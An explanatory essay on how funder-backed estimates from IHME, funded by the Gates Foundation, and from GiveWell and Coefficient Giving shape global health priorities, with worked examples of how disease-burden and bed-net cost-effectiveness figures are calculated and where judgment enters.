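# How Funder-Backed Estimates Set Priorities in Global Health and Philanthropy, and What Carries Over to AI Safety

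## Who pays for the numbers, and how a number can change a grantee's priorities

Governments, aid agencies and charities decide where to spend money on health partly by looking at estimates, such as how many people malaria kills in Chad or how many deaths a thousand dollars' worth of bed nets prevents. About 60 million people die in a normal year, and according to The Nation fewer than half of them leave a medical record that names a cause, so many causes of death have to be estimated. Producing the estimates is expensive, and some of the money comes from the same people who pay for the bed nets.

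A *funder-backed estimate* is a number produced by a funder's own staff or by an organisation that gets most of its money from the funder. Two producers of these estimates have been especially influential in global health. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington uses mostly Gates Foundation money to estimate death and illness by cause around the world. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, calculates how much good particular programmes do per dollar and uses the results to direct several hundred million dollars a year.

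Organisations that receive a large funder's money (its *grantees*) often share its view of which problems matter. The funder may have convinced them, pressured them, or selected them because they already agreed. Which of these happened affects how much their agreement is worth as evidence that the priorities are right. If a funder picked fifty organisations because they already shared its priorities, their agreement may add very little to the funder's own opinion, even though it looks like fifty separate judgments.

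### Persuasion, pressure and selection

In a hypothetical province with ten health charities, a foundation's analysts estimate that diarrhoea kills three times as many children as anyone had thought.

*Persuasion* happens when a grantee changes its priorities because it finds the analysis convincing. Suppose a charity that runs eye clinics reads the estimate, compares it with the burial records of two villages, finds that the two agree, and retrains half its nurses to treat dehydration. It would have done the same if the number had come from a university with no money to give.

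*Pressure* happens when a grantee changes its priorities, or keeps quiet, because it needs the money. For example, the director of a vaccination charity thinks the estimate is wrong because the analysts never looked at the province's hospital data. But the foundation pays two-thirds of the charity's staff, and the grant comes up for renewal in the spring. The director adds a diarrhoea programme to next year's plan and leaves the doubts out.

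Under *selection*, a funder pays groups that already agree with it, so the field's priorities shift even though nobody changes their mind. Three of the ten charities were treating diarrhoea before the estimate existed, and the foundation funds those three. Five years later, the three have quadrupled in size, two of the other seven have closed, and most health workers in the province treat diarrhoea.

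In principle, persuasion, pressure and selection leave different traces. Persuasion should also show up among organisations that never took the money, and it should outlast the grant. Changes made under pressure should fade once the money stops, and former staff may describe them differently from current staff. Selection is hard to see inside a single organisation, because its priorities look the same before and after, so one has to look at which organisations grew and whom they hired. In practice the three mix, so a charity that sincerely believes diarrhoea is the bigger problem may still keep quiet about a flaw in the number.

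Influence can also run the other way, from the analysts to the funder, and the history of IHME begins with something like that.

### How IHME came to be

The World Bank commissioned the original Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) in 1992, according to *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (Mathers, 2020). The Bank wanted it for its 1993 World Development Report, *Investing in Health*, which recommended packages of cost-effective treatments for countries at different income levels. Christopher Murray at Harvard and Alan Lopez at the World Health Organization (WHO) led the work, with more than 100 scientists contributing. They estimated the toll of over 100 diseases and injuries in eight world regions for 1990. To compare conditions that kill with conditions that only disable, they introduced the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents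 one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness.

The GBD began partly out of distrust of the people who then supplied the figures. *Metric partnerships* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020) reports that separate WHO programmes had until then produced the estimates for their own diseases, and that these leaned heavily towards overestimation. The GBD had three stated aims: to separate the measurement of health problems from advocacy for particular policies, to bring non-fatal illness into the debate, and to express health problems in units that economists could use. Murray kept returning to the theme of taking the numbers away from people with a stake in them.

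Bill Gates read the 1993 work and, by his own later account, it changed his view. He told *Scientific American* in 2014, in remarks quoted by The Nation, that he had been amazed to learn that 12 million children were dying every year, and that a fairly short list of diseases caused most of the deaths. His foundation went on to give almost $40 billion to global health and development. He was recalling this two decades later, so his account is weak evidence of what moved him. If it is roughly right, the estimates influenced Gates well before his foundation began paying for them, which is enough to explain some of the later agreement between the Gates Foundation and IHME.

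Murray moved to WHO in 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland became its Director-General and wanted a stronger focus on evidence. WHO began publishing regular updates of the GBD and used the results in its *World Health Report 2000* to rank its member states' health systems. Countries near the bottom complained. According to Tichenor and Sridhar, the GBD lost its most powerful supporter inside WHO when Brundtland left in 2003. Murray went back to Harvard the same year.

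From there he argued that another organisation should do the job. In *Monitoring global health*, Murray, Lopez and Wibulpolprasert (2004) listed four things that good health information requires, including better methods of measurement and stronger national capacity. They judged one of the four, reporting comparable results to the world, to be the weakest and getting worse. They wrote that WHO had too many other functions to do it well, and that the world needed a new, independent monitoring organisation.

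According to Mathers, who managed WHO's burden of disease work from 2002 to 2018, Murray and his co-authors mainly argued that WHO departments compile the statistics that measure their own performance, and that member states press the agency to accept biased data. WHO answered that its constitution gives it the task of compiling the statistics, that it is accountable to its member states, and that consulting countries before publication improves the data.

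Mathers confirms that some member states, large and small, put substantial pressure on WHO to alter figures, and that some departments interpreted the data in ways that flattered their achievements or helped their fundraising. But he also says that senior management failed to back the standard methods only once between 2003 and mid-2017. He cleared the statistics himself, so he is not a neutral witness. An institute outside WHO avoids pressure from member states but still needs funding. Mathers points out that IHME's independence depends on its director's willingness to resist the Gates Foundation, just as WHO's depends on its leaders' willingness to resist governments, and this point does not depend on his neutrality.

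In February 2007, *U. Wash Program Courts Murray*, an article by Sun in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that Murray was asking the Gates Foundation to fund an institute in Seattle. He had earlier planned a similar institute at Harvard with $115 million from Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle. Ellison withdrew in the summer of 2006, citing a loss of faith in the university after its president, Lawrence Summers, resigned.

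The University of Washington announced the institute that June. University of Washington Magazine's *Historic gift helps launch global health metrics institute* lists its three tasks as monitoring health, evaluating health programmes independently, and making the data freely available. The university put in $20 million alongside the Gates money. Julio Frenk, Mexico's former health minister, chaired the board. He had worked with Murray at WHO and was by then a senior fellow at the Gates Foundation. Brundtland and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who later became head of WHO, also sat on the founding board.

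The Nation describes the founding as Gates's decision to set up a competitor to WHO and lure Murray from Harvard. Sun's report, written during the negotiations, suggests a more mutual arrangement. Murray had the plan and had nearly built it with another billionaire's money. The Gates Foundation didn't have to persuade him to measure the burden of disease, which he had been doing for some fifteen years. In the terms above, this looks like selection, because the foundation chose an analyst whose approach it already admired and funded his work on a much larger scale. Gates said openly that he wanted "to make sure that everybody views this as the definitive source of information". He was seeking *analytic authority*, the standing that leads others to use one's estimates as the default account of the facts.

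### What the Gates Foundation has paid

The Gates Foundation's database entry for the founding grant, *University of Washington* (2007), lists a commitment of $105,228,184 over 122 months to create IHME. In January 2017, by which time IHME had grown from three people to more than 300, the Gates Foundation (2017) committed another $279 million over ten years. That grant was to pay for coordinating the GBD, tracking health spending worldwide and modelling future scenarios. It also gave core support for faculty, students and staff, which pays salaries whatever the project.

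A foundation spokesperson told The Nation that the foundation had given IHME $613 million by late 2019, plus $210 million for a building to house the institute and other global health researchers. The largest grant yet, $540.2 million over ten years, came in August 2026. According to the University of Washington, the grant will pay to expand the GBD from roughly 925 locations to nearly 5,000 and will support IHME's health forecasting and its tracking of health spending.

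These figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The $613 million is a running total that includes the 2007 grant and however much of the 2017 grant the foundation had counted by the end of 2019, while the 2017 and 2026 sums are each pledged for a whole decade. The 2007 and 2017 grants total about $384 million, so at least $229 million of the $613 million must have reached IHME through other grants.

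The latest Gates grant to IHME averages about $54 million a year, nearly twice the $28 million of the previous one, yet IHME told GeekWire that the money keeps it at a "steady state" and that it plans no significant hiring. It employed 425 people in fiscal 2026, down from 469 the year before. Presumably other Gates grants had been covering part of the difference, and inflation accounts for some of the rest.

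The foundation supplies roughly 60% of IHME's budget, and the rest comes from federal grants, projects with other countries and other philanthropies. IHME's numbers are therefore funder-backed by the definition above. An institute that gets 60% of its income from one source would have good reason to avoid offending it. This creates the conditions for pressure, but it is not evidence that anyone has applied any. The long grants give IHME some independence, because a director whose core funding is up for renewal about once a decade has more room to disappoint the funder than one who faces renewal every year. However, other sources of funding are getting scarcer. By IHME's own tracking, development assistance for health fell 21% between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the United States cut its spending by 67%.

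### GiveWell, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky launched GiveWell in 2007, the same year as IHME, to find charities backed by good evidence and recommend them to donors. GiveWell's staff use a *cost-effectiveness model* to calculate how much good each programme does per dollar, and compare the result with a *funding bar*, the level a programme must reach before GiveWell will fund it.

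GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* says that GiveWell raised $616 million from February 2025 to January 2026 and directed $427 million through 128 grants to 67 organisations. Malaria prevention and treatment received 39% of the money directed. GiveWell expects its grantmaking to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. Donors mostly leave the choice of grants to its staff. About 95% of the money raised came without instructions to support a particular charity, except where GiveWell had asked a donor to support one.

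More than 35,000 donors gave that year, but one, Good Ventures, has historically given much more than the rest. It is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its money reaches GiveWell's recommended programmes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. GiveWell counts $100 million from Coefficient Giving among the funds it raised in the 2025 year, or 16% of the total, down from about a quarter the year before. Coefficient's money made up a larger share, about 30%, of what GiveWell directed to grants in that period. That came to $128 million, some of it from earlier commitments. Good Ventures' own share is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Coefficient also handles other donors' money. In 2025 those donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed across all its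 causes.

Open Philanthropy began as part of GiveWell (Karnofsky, 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). In 2011 GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs, a research arm open to any cause, and formed a partnership with Good Ventures. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It served a few very rich donors, while GiveWell served many ordinary ones. It also stopped insisting on proven programmes and instead chose causes that looked important, neglected and tractable, including some long shots. On 1 June 2017 it became a separate company, and GiveWell sold it assets and transferred staff to it. One of Karnofsky's reasons for the split was that Open Philanthropy did "significantly more debatable work", and he did not want that to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness.

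GiveWell and Coefficient Giving remain linked through their boards. Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient's. As one safeguard, GiveWell limits support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017). In the 2025 year, Coefficient contributed about $40,000 of the $23 million in operating expenses. Good Ventures could therefore greatly reduce the amount GiveWell can give away, but it could not easily threaten the salaries of the people who build the models. IHME has no comparable protection from the Gates Foundation.

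The funding has not been automatic either. When Coefficient Giving made its previous commitment in 2023, GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025. But in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving set aside more than before, on top of over $1 billion in earlier commitments. It expects the allocation to be a little over 10% of its giving for the year.

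### Three arrangements

A funder pays IHME, an outside institute, for estimates. IHME gives out no aid, so a health ministry that ignores the GBD loses nothing from IHME. If the ministry changes its budget after reading the estimates, persuasion is at least a natural first guess. Pressure would have to come from a funder that uses the estimates, and one such funder is the Gates Foundation, which is also IHME's main funder. Tichenor and Sridhar quote IHME's founding principle, which is to separate the measurement of health programmes from running and advocating them. The institute's staff may well keep to it, but the foundation pays for both the measurement and many of the programmes.

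At GiveWell, the people who produce the estimates also direct the money. A charity whose programme falls below the funding bar can expect to lose its grant, so it hears GiveWell's reasoning and the financial consequence at the same time, from the same people. If it then redesigns its programme, even its own managers might struggle to say whether the reasoning or the money persuaded them.

Open Philanthropy's work on artificial intelligence (AI) differed in that the funder's own staff wrote the analysis. Its researchers published influential reports on AI while their colleagues made grants in AI safety, a field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates the first of these grants to 2015, when the field was tiny and very few philanthropists took it seriously. Selection is an obvious possibility here, because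 an early funder can shape a small field without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which of its few groups get to grow.

Cost-effectiveness estimates can depend on who makes them. In 2025, researchers at GiveWell and Coefficient Giving estimated the cost-effectiveness of a sample of grants from each organisation. Coefficient's estimates were on average 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but roughly three times as high for Coefficient's own. Coefficient attributes this largely to the kind of grant, since it makes more speculative bets on policy and research, and GiveWell is more sceptical of those. Different researchers looked at different grants in each round, so nobody can isolate the cause. Coefficient's staff also guess that they are mildly biased towards their own work, and they now apply a correction of 1.6 when converting between the two sets of estimates. That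 correction contributed to GiveWell's larger allocation in 2026.

A funder's arrangement can change. Three of the longest-serving researchers on Coefficient's AI strategy work, Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, left during 2025. In the letter, Coefficient's chief executive describes the outside research organisations METR and Forethought as good places for such work, and says Coefficient can fund it there in some cases. Where it does, its position is closer to that of the Gates Foundation, which funds IHME.

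## How a disease burden estimate is made, and where judgment enters

In the latest round of the Global Burden of Disease study, GBD 2023, IHME estimates that malaria killed 670,000 people in 2023. Malaria is most common in countries that register few deaths, so IHME has to infer this figure instead of adding up death certificates. At most steps, somebody makes a choice that the data don't settle. Some choices are technical, such as how incomplete a country's death records can be before IHME discards them. Others concern values, such as whether a year of life lost in the distant future matters as much as a year lost now.

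The round covers 375 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories, for every year from 1990 to 2023. More than 14,000 collaborators helped supply and review the data. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* explains the methods for deaths, and *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* explains the methods for illness and risk factors. The Gates Foundation funded the paper on deaths, which states that the funders had no role in the study's design, analysis or writing. If that is accurate, the funders did not interfere directly with the numbers, though they could still choose which work to fund.

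### From a death to a recorded cause

About 100 countries have complete or nearly complete death records, Murray told the online magazine Think Global Health. These records give IHME a regular count of deaths by cause, age and sex. For the other countries, IHME has to use evidence that Murray called "much less robust", and he saw no real progress on death registration in sub-Saharan Africa. IHME had 317,000 data sources of all kinds for the previous round, with a median of 1,500 per country, but Murray thinks the number of sources matters much less than whether a country registers its deaths.

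Suppose a four-year-old girl in a village in Chad gets a high fever, has convulsions and dies at home without seeing a doctor. Months later, an interviewer may visit her family and ask a long list of questions, such as how long the fever lasted, whether she coughed and whether her neck was stiff. A doctor or a computer program then assigns a cause of death from the answers. This procedure, called a *verbal autopsy*, works well enough for a drowning, but fever and convulsions could mean malaria, meningitis or several other infections. Herrera, Enuameh and colleagues (2017) note in *A systematic review and synthesis of the strengths and limitations of measuring malaria mortality* that the method has many recognised weaknesses, which are worst for malaria.

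Testing tissue is a more direct way to find the cause of death. *Burden of child mortality from malaria in high endemic areas* describes seven sites where staff take small tissue samples from young children who have died and test them for malaria and other infections. A panel then decides the cause from the test results, the clinical records and the verbal autopsy. Few deaths are investigated this way. According to Rethink Priorities' *Better data for better disease burden estimates*, the Malaria Atlas Project, which produces the GBD's malaria figures jointly with IHME, most wants more tissue sampling in children under five. For now, the mortality estimates rely mainly on outdated verbal autopsies.

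Clinic records can be poor too. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (Abdi, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) cites a Nigerian analysis that compared clinics' maternal health records with the digital reports of the same data. Agreement between the two was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### Correcting and reassigning deaths

Many death certificates don't name an underlying cause. A doctor may write only that the patient's heart stopped, which is true of everyone who dies. IHME calls such entries *garbage codes* and redistributes the deaths among plausible underlying causes.

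The rules for doing this can be blunt. For one set of records, IHME's *Malaria trends between 1980 and 2010* (2012) assigned 40% of children's deaths from "convulsions" and 10% of adults' to malaria. For "anaemia" in verbal autopsies, it used a model of how much malaria lowers haemoglobin compared with other causes of anaemia. IHME may well have changed these rules since, but under a rule like the one for convulsions, the girl in Chad would count as 0.4 of a malaria death if the interviewer recorded nothing else. Using 30% instead of 40% would have attributed a quarter fewer of these children's deaths to malaria.

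IHME also corrects data from countries with good records. In 2020–22 doctors attributed some COVID-19 deaths to other causes. For GBD 2023, IHME used a machine-learning program to find causes whose death counts had jumped above their earlier trend, and checked whether the jump followed the COVID-19 death rate. Where it did, IHME moved part of the excess to COVID-19. The size of the excess depends on how many people would have died without a pandemic, which nobody can observe. IHME averaged two estimates of that number, one from the trend of the previous five years and one from global death rates.

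Some data are too poor to correct. IHME discards a source if more than half of its deaths in a given place and year carry the worst garbage codes, or if it captures less than half of the deaths that occurred. These rules removed 283 country-years of data from GBD 2023. IHME scales up the remaining sources to account for unregistered deaths. Suppose a country registers 6,000 of an estimated 10,000 deaths, and 600 of the 6,000 are from malaria. IHME applies that 10% share to all 10,000, which gives 1,000 malaria deaths. It does this separately for each age group and sex. The calculation assumes that unregistered deaths have the same mix of causes as registered ones. But people whose deaths go unregistered probably live in poorer and more remote places, where malaria is more common, so the true number could easily be higher.

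### Filling the gaps

IHME publishes an estimate for every age group, sex, place and year, including those for which it has no cause-of-death data at all. To fill the gaps it uses *covariates*, which are related quantities, such as income or bed net coverage, that it can measure or estimate more easily. If malaria death rates are lower where more people sleep under nets, a model can predict fewer deaths in a district that has plenty of nets and no death records. (Anyone who then uses the prediction as evidence that nets save lives is arguing in a circle.)

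For 214 of the 292 fatal causes, IHME chooses its covariates with a tool called the Cause of Death Ensemble model, or CODEm. The tool fits many statistical models with different combinations of covariates, measures how well each one predicts data held back from the fitting, and combines the results into one estimate. This is surely better than letting an analyst pick the model. But the test can only use places that have data, so a model might predict deaths in Colombia well and be badly wrong about Chad without the test revealing it.

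Estimating malaria takes extra steps. Vivarium Research's *Malaria*, a summary of the models in the previous round, describes how the modellers estimate the rate of malaria cases on a grid of five-kilometre squares. They multiply each square's rate by its population, add up the squares to get a national total, and combine the cases with an estimate of how often a case is fatal. If the evidence on deaths comes from old verbal autopsies, a finer grid does not improve it, however precise the maps look. The evidence on cases may also get thinner. It has come largely from measurements of how many people carry the parasite, and Rethink Priorities reports that the household survey programme behind much of this work, the Demographic and Health Surveys, has an uncertain future. The modellers expect to rely more on routine case reports.

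### Making the causes add up

Murray told Think Global Health that if one added up the claims for each disease before the GBD, the world's population was "dying three times over". He has an interest in making the earlier numbers sound bad, but anyone who estimates diseases one at a time faces this problem.

IHME estimates total deaths separately, then scales the deaths from each cause so that they add up to that total. This step is called CodCorrect in IHME's list of the code it uses for malaria. In a simplified example, the models for each cause add up to 12,000 deaths in a country, but the estimated total is 10,000. IHME multiplies the deaths from each cause by 10/12, so an estimate of 1,200 malaria deaths becomes 1,000.

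The scaling prevents double counting, but it also spreads errors from one disease to another. Suppose the heart disease model wrongly adds 3,000 deaths. The causes now add up to 15,000, so IHME multiplies each one by 10/15, and the malaria estimate falls to 800 even though the evidence on malaria hasn't changed.

### How uncertain the result is

IHME runs the calculation 250 times, each time drawing different values for the uncertain inputs. The published figure is the average of the 250 results, and the published range leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of them. IHME knows fairly well how many people died in 2023, estimating 60.0 million deaths with a range of 59.0 to 61.2 million. It is much less certain how many of them died of malaria, with a range of 261,000 to 1.26 million, almost a fivefold difference.

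Its estimate of the trend is more certain. Malaria deaths fell by an estimated 24% between 2000 and 2023, with a range of 11% to 46%. The greater certainty makes sense if many of the errors are the same in both years and so largely cancel out.

A range of this kind reflects only the uncertainty that the modellers put into it. All 250 runs use the same 50% cutoff for incomplete records, for example, so the range can't show what a different cutoff would do. Sometimes the modellers leave out a source of uncertainty on purpose. According to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, the ranges for the harm done by risk factors allow for unexplained disagreement between studies, except in the case of tobacco. IHME made the exception because of concerns about how people would interpret such wide ranges when making policy. That may have been sensible, since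 the evidence that smoking kills is strong. But it means the range for tobacco isn't directly comparable with the range for red meat, which does allow for that disagreement.

IHME began publishing uncertainty ranges with GBD 2010, its first round. Abdi and colleagues complain that the ranges are routinely dropped before the estimates reach policymakers. Each new round also replaces the whole series back to 1990, so the estimate for 2005 can change twenty years later because the methods or data have changed. Readers who compare a 2005 figure from one round with a 2015 figure from another may mistake a change in methods or data for a change in health.

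### From deaths to DALYs

The DALY, which lets IHME compare malaria with back pain, has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost = deaths × standard remaining life expectancy at the age of death

Years lived with disability = prevalence × disability weight

IHME bases its standard life expectancy on the lowest death rate that any country has achieved at each age, and applies it everywhere. By this method, a child who dies in Niger, where the average age at death in 2023 was about 22, loses as many years as a child of the same age who dies in Japan. This is a moral choice and an attractive one, because with local life expectancies a child's death would count for less in a poorer country. Malaria's 670,000 deaths come to 49.1 million years of life lost, or about 73 years each.

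The *disability weight* runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If 1,000 people live for a year with a condition weighted 0.2, together they lose 200 years of healthy life. For people with several conditions, IHME multiplies the fractions of health that each condition leaves instead of adding the weights. Someone with conditions weighted 0.2 and 0.3 keeps 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of full health and so loses 0.44, not 0.5. If the weights were added, a person with enough minor conditions could have a total above 1, which would rate their health as worse than death.

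The world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, of which 1.81 billion were years of life lost and 990 million were years lived with disability. The range for years of life lost is narrow, from 1.78 to 1.84 billion, while the range for years lived with disability is 756 million to 1.28 billion.

### What discounting does to the ranking

The original DALY also discounted future years and gave years in childhood and old age less weight than years in between, as Mathers describes.

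At the 3% discount rate once used, a year of life lost *t* years from now counts as e^(−0.03*t*) of a year lost today. A year lost 30 years from now counts as 0.41, and one lost 90 years from now as 0.07. For a person with *L* years remaining, the total is

(1 − e^(−0.03*L*)) / 0.03

Without discounting, the death of a baby with 90 years remaining counts as 90 lost years and the death of an adult with 30 years remaining counts as 30, a ratio of 3. With discounting, they count as about 31 and 20, a ratio near 1.6, and no death can count as more than 33.3. Discounting therefore lowers the ranking of diseases that kill children relative to those that kill adults.

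The effect is large enough to change how real diseases rank. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* gives deaths and years of life lost for malaria, which kills many young children, and for dementia, which mostly kills older people. The discounted figures below come from applying the formula to the average years lost per death.

| | Malaria | Alzheimer's disease and other dementias |
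|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 2023 | 670,000 | 2.21 million |
| Years lost per death, no discounting | 73 | 12.5 |
| Total years lost, no discounting | 49.1 million | 27.6 million |
| Years lost per death, 3% discounting | about 30 | about 10 |
| Total years lost, 3% discounting | about 20 million | about 23 million |

Without discounting, malaria causes the loss of almost twice as many years of life as dementia, but with discounting it causes slightly fewer. The uncertainty ranges for the two diseases overlap heavily, and working from averages slightly overstates both discounted totals, so these figures are rough. Still, the ranking depends on whether to discount, which is a value judgment that better data couldn't settle.

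There are reasonable arguments for and against discounting future health. Economists routinely discount costs, and if they discount money but not health, postponing a health programme can always look better than starting it. But it is hard to explain why the sixtieth year of a child's life should be worth a fraction of this year just because it comes later.

IHME dropped both discounting and age weights in GBD 2010, though Tichenor and Sridhar date the end of age weighting to a set of papers in 1997. Dropping the discount rate gave child deaths more weight relative to adult deaths, which suited the Gates Foundation because it works mainly on diseases of poor children. But critics had objected to discounting and age weights since the 1990s, so the change can be explained without the foundation's influence.

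### Who set the disability weights

In the 1990s the disability weights came from a panel of health professionals, most of them from rich countries. Abdi and colleagues describe how the panel evaluated 22 conditions using the *person trade-off* method and rated the rest by analogy. A typical question asks how many people with some condition would have to gain a year of life to match the benefit of an extra year for 1,000 healthy people. A respondent who answers 2,000 for blindness values a year of a blind person's life at half a healthy year, so blindness gets a weight of 0.5. Many people would refuse to answer such a question. Critics pointed out that nobody had asked the people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America who lived with many of these conditions.

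These weights lasted a long time. Mathers writes that disability weights were the main part of the burden estimates that WHO did not fully redo in its comprehensive update for 2004, although it revised quite a few of them.

For GBD 2010, IHME replaced the panel with surveys of the general public, including people in some low- and middle-income countries. Respondents compared descriptions of hypothetical people in different states of health. The more respondents agree on which person is worse off, the larger the estimated gap in severity between the two states. Making these comparisons is much easier than trading lives against each other. The switch to surveys also moved authority from doctors to the public, which is not obviously right in every case. A doctor has seen many patients with psychosis, while most survey respondents have seen few or none. Tichenor and Sridhar list this among the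 long-running disputes over the weights, along with whether to use the judgment of individuals or of society as a whole.

The new surveys did not settle whether one set of weights fits the whole world. Abdi and colleagues report that a household survey in Cape Town produced weights that differed significantly from the GBD 2010 set. They also cite a study of hospital treatments in India in which the estimated benefit varied substantially with the weights the researchers used. The choice of weights could change how cost-effective a treatment looked compared with others.

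A difference in Cape Town doesn't show that the global weights are wrong everywhere, or whether they are too high or too low. Local weights would make a global ranking hard to interpret, because the same broken hip would count for more in one country than in another. But if people in Cape Town suffer more from a condition than the global weight implies, perhaps because they have no wheelchair or no paved street to use it on, a single weight leaves out part of their loss.

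How much the disability weights matter depends on the disease. Low back pain accounted for 70.4 million years lived with disability in 2023. If its weights were half as large, the figure would fall to about 35 million. Heart disease from blocked arteries accounted for 193 million DALYs, but only 10 million of those were years lived with disability. Halving its weights would remove about 5 million DALYs, less than 3% of the total. Changing the weights would therefore mostly affect the estimates for conditions such as back pain and depression, and would hardly change how the diseases that kill the most people rank against each other.

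### What a burden figure cannot say

A funder needs to know how much of a disease it could prevent and at what price, and the size of the burden measures neither. Suppose one disease causes 10 million DALYs a year in a country, and the best available programme would prevent 1% of them for $100 million, or $1,000 per DALY. Another disease causes only 1 million DALYs a year, but a programme could prevent half of them for $50 million, or $100 per DALY, a tenth of the price.

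The GBD paper *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* attributes 45.5% of all DALYs in 2023 to the 88 risk factors, which range from high blood pressure to unsafe water. IHME calculates this share by comparing the world as it is with one in which everyone's exposure to each risk is at the least harmful level. For smoking, that means a world without smokers. No health ministry can bring about such a world, and the calculation doesn't include the cost of getting part of the way there.

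The standard life expectancy creates a similar gap. When a young child in Niger dies of malaria, IHME counts close to 90 years of life lost. A bed net that prevents the death gives the child fewer years than that, because the child still faces the other risks of growing up in Niger.

To find out what a net programme would achieve, an analyst can start from the estimated number of malaria deaths in the area. The share of those deaths that nets prevent has to come from trials, and the cost from the people who buy and deliver the nets.

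## How GiveWell calculates what a donation achieves

Suppose a charity can protect one child from malaria for a year for $10. With $1 million it can provide 100,000 child-years of protection. If malaria kills 5 in every 1,000 unprotected children each year, 500 of these children would have died without the charity. If the protection prevents 40% of those deaths, the charity averts 200 of them, at $5,000 each. In general,

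cost per death averted = cost per child-year ÷ (death rate × effect)

Now suppose the death rate came from IHME, and the next round of the GBD lowers it to 2.5 per 1,000. The charity's work hasn't changed, but the estimate falls to 100 deaths averted, at $10,000 each. A funder that supports only programmes below a certain cost per death averted might drop the charity because of the revision.

### Bed nets in Ituri

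GiveWell's models use the same basic calculation, with more lines. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), one of GiveWell's four top charities, buys bed nets treated with an insecticide that kills or repels mosquitoes. In August 2025, GiveWell recommended giving AMF $9.6 million to deliver 4.4 million nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell (2026) estimates that this grant does 16 times as much good per dollar (written as 16x) as its benchmark, a simple form of cash aid.

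The table lists the model's main inputs. GiveWell's staff give each input a range that they think has about a 50% chance of containing the true value. The last column shows the overall result at each end of that range, with the other inputs held fixed.

| | Best guess | Range | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21x to 13x |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18x to 14x |
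| Years of protection from a net | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11x to 21x |
| Yearly death rate from malaria, under fives | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6x to 25x |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13x to 19x |
| Adjustment for other benefits and downsides | +53% | +42% to +63% | 15x to 17x |
| Adjustment for problems specific to the grantee | −25% | −50% to 0% | 11x to 21x |
| Adjustment for money other funders would have spent | −4% | −6% to −1% | 15x to 16x |

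At $24 per child, the grant reaches about 400,000 children under five, of whom about 300,000 would not otherwise have slept under a net. Multiplying those 300,000 children by 1.5 years, a death rate of 1.1% and an effect of 50% gives about 2,500 deaths averted, at $3,800 each. The death rate is by far the most important source of uncertainty.

The $24 is much more than the cost of a net because most of the people who sleep under nets are not young children. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the calculation for Uganda, where delivering a net cost about $4.25. People used 63% of the nets, an average of 1.8 people slept under each net in use, and 17% of the population was under five. Each delivered net therefore protected about 0.2 young children on average, at a cost of about $22 per child. In Ituri, the $24 covers both buying the nets and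 delivering them. An earlier grant had already paid for the nets, so GiveWell credits the delivery grant with only a share of the campaign's results.

GiveWell's estimate of how many people in Ituri use their nets was partly a judgment call. An outside organisation had ranked Ituri as a low priority for nets, mainly because surveys suggested that few people there used them. GiveWell doubted this, because the latest survey had probably taken place just before or during a net campaign, when many old nets were worn out. AMF had found 72% use in Ituri and 77% nationally when it monitored use 18 months after the 2021 campaign. GiveWell compromised by using 62% for Ituri, which is its national estimate cut by 15%. That seems reasonable, but AMF's monitoring is not an independent check, because AMF stood to receive the grant.

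Nets also wear out. The 2023 report compares modern nets with those in the original trials, which followed people for about a year. One common brand gave an estimated 98% of the trial nets' protection in its first year, 77% in its second and 52% in its third, equivalent to 2.27 years of the trial nets' protection. The figure for Uganda is 2.0 years after adjusting for less durable brands and for nets that families already owned. Nets wear out faster in the DRC, and GiveWell uses 1.5 years for Ituri.

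### From trials to a province

GiveWell's estimate of how well nets work starts from Pryce and colleagues' 2018 review of 23 studies, which found that distributing nets reduced malaria cases by 45%. Only about 70% of people in the trials slept under their nets, so the effect of sleeping under one should be larger. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which explains a $96 million grant from December 2024, estimates that full protection reduces young children's malaria deaths by 68%. GiveWell then adjusts for local conditions, such as insecticide-resistant mosquitoes, and uses 50% for Ituri.

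*Guide to interpreting this cost-effectiveness analysis*, which accompanies GiveWell's nets model, distinguishes two kinds of discount. An *internal validity* adjustment allows for a study being wrong about the people it studied, while an *external validity* adjustment allows for differences between the study and the programme. For example, staff in some trials visited families to encourage them to use their nets, which a campaign across a whole province can't easily do. In 2023 GiveWell therefore assumed that use would be 10% lower than in the trials. It chose 10% as a best guess after looking at several sources, without using a formula.

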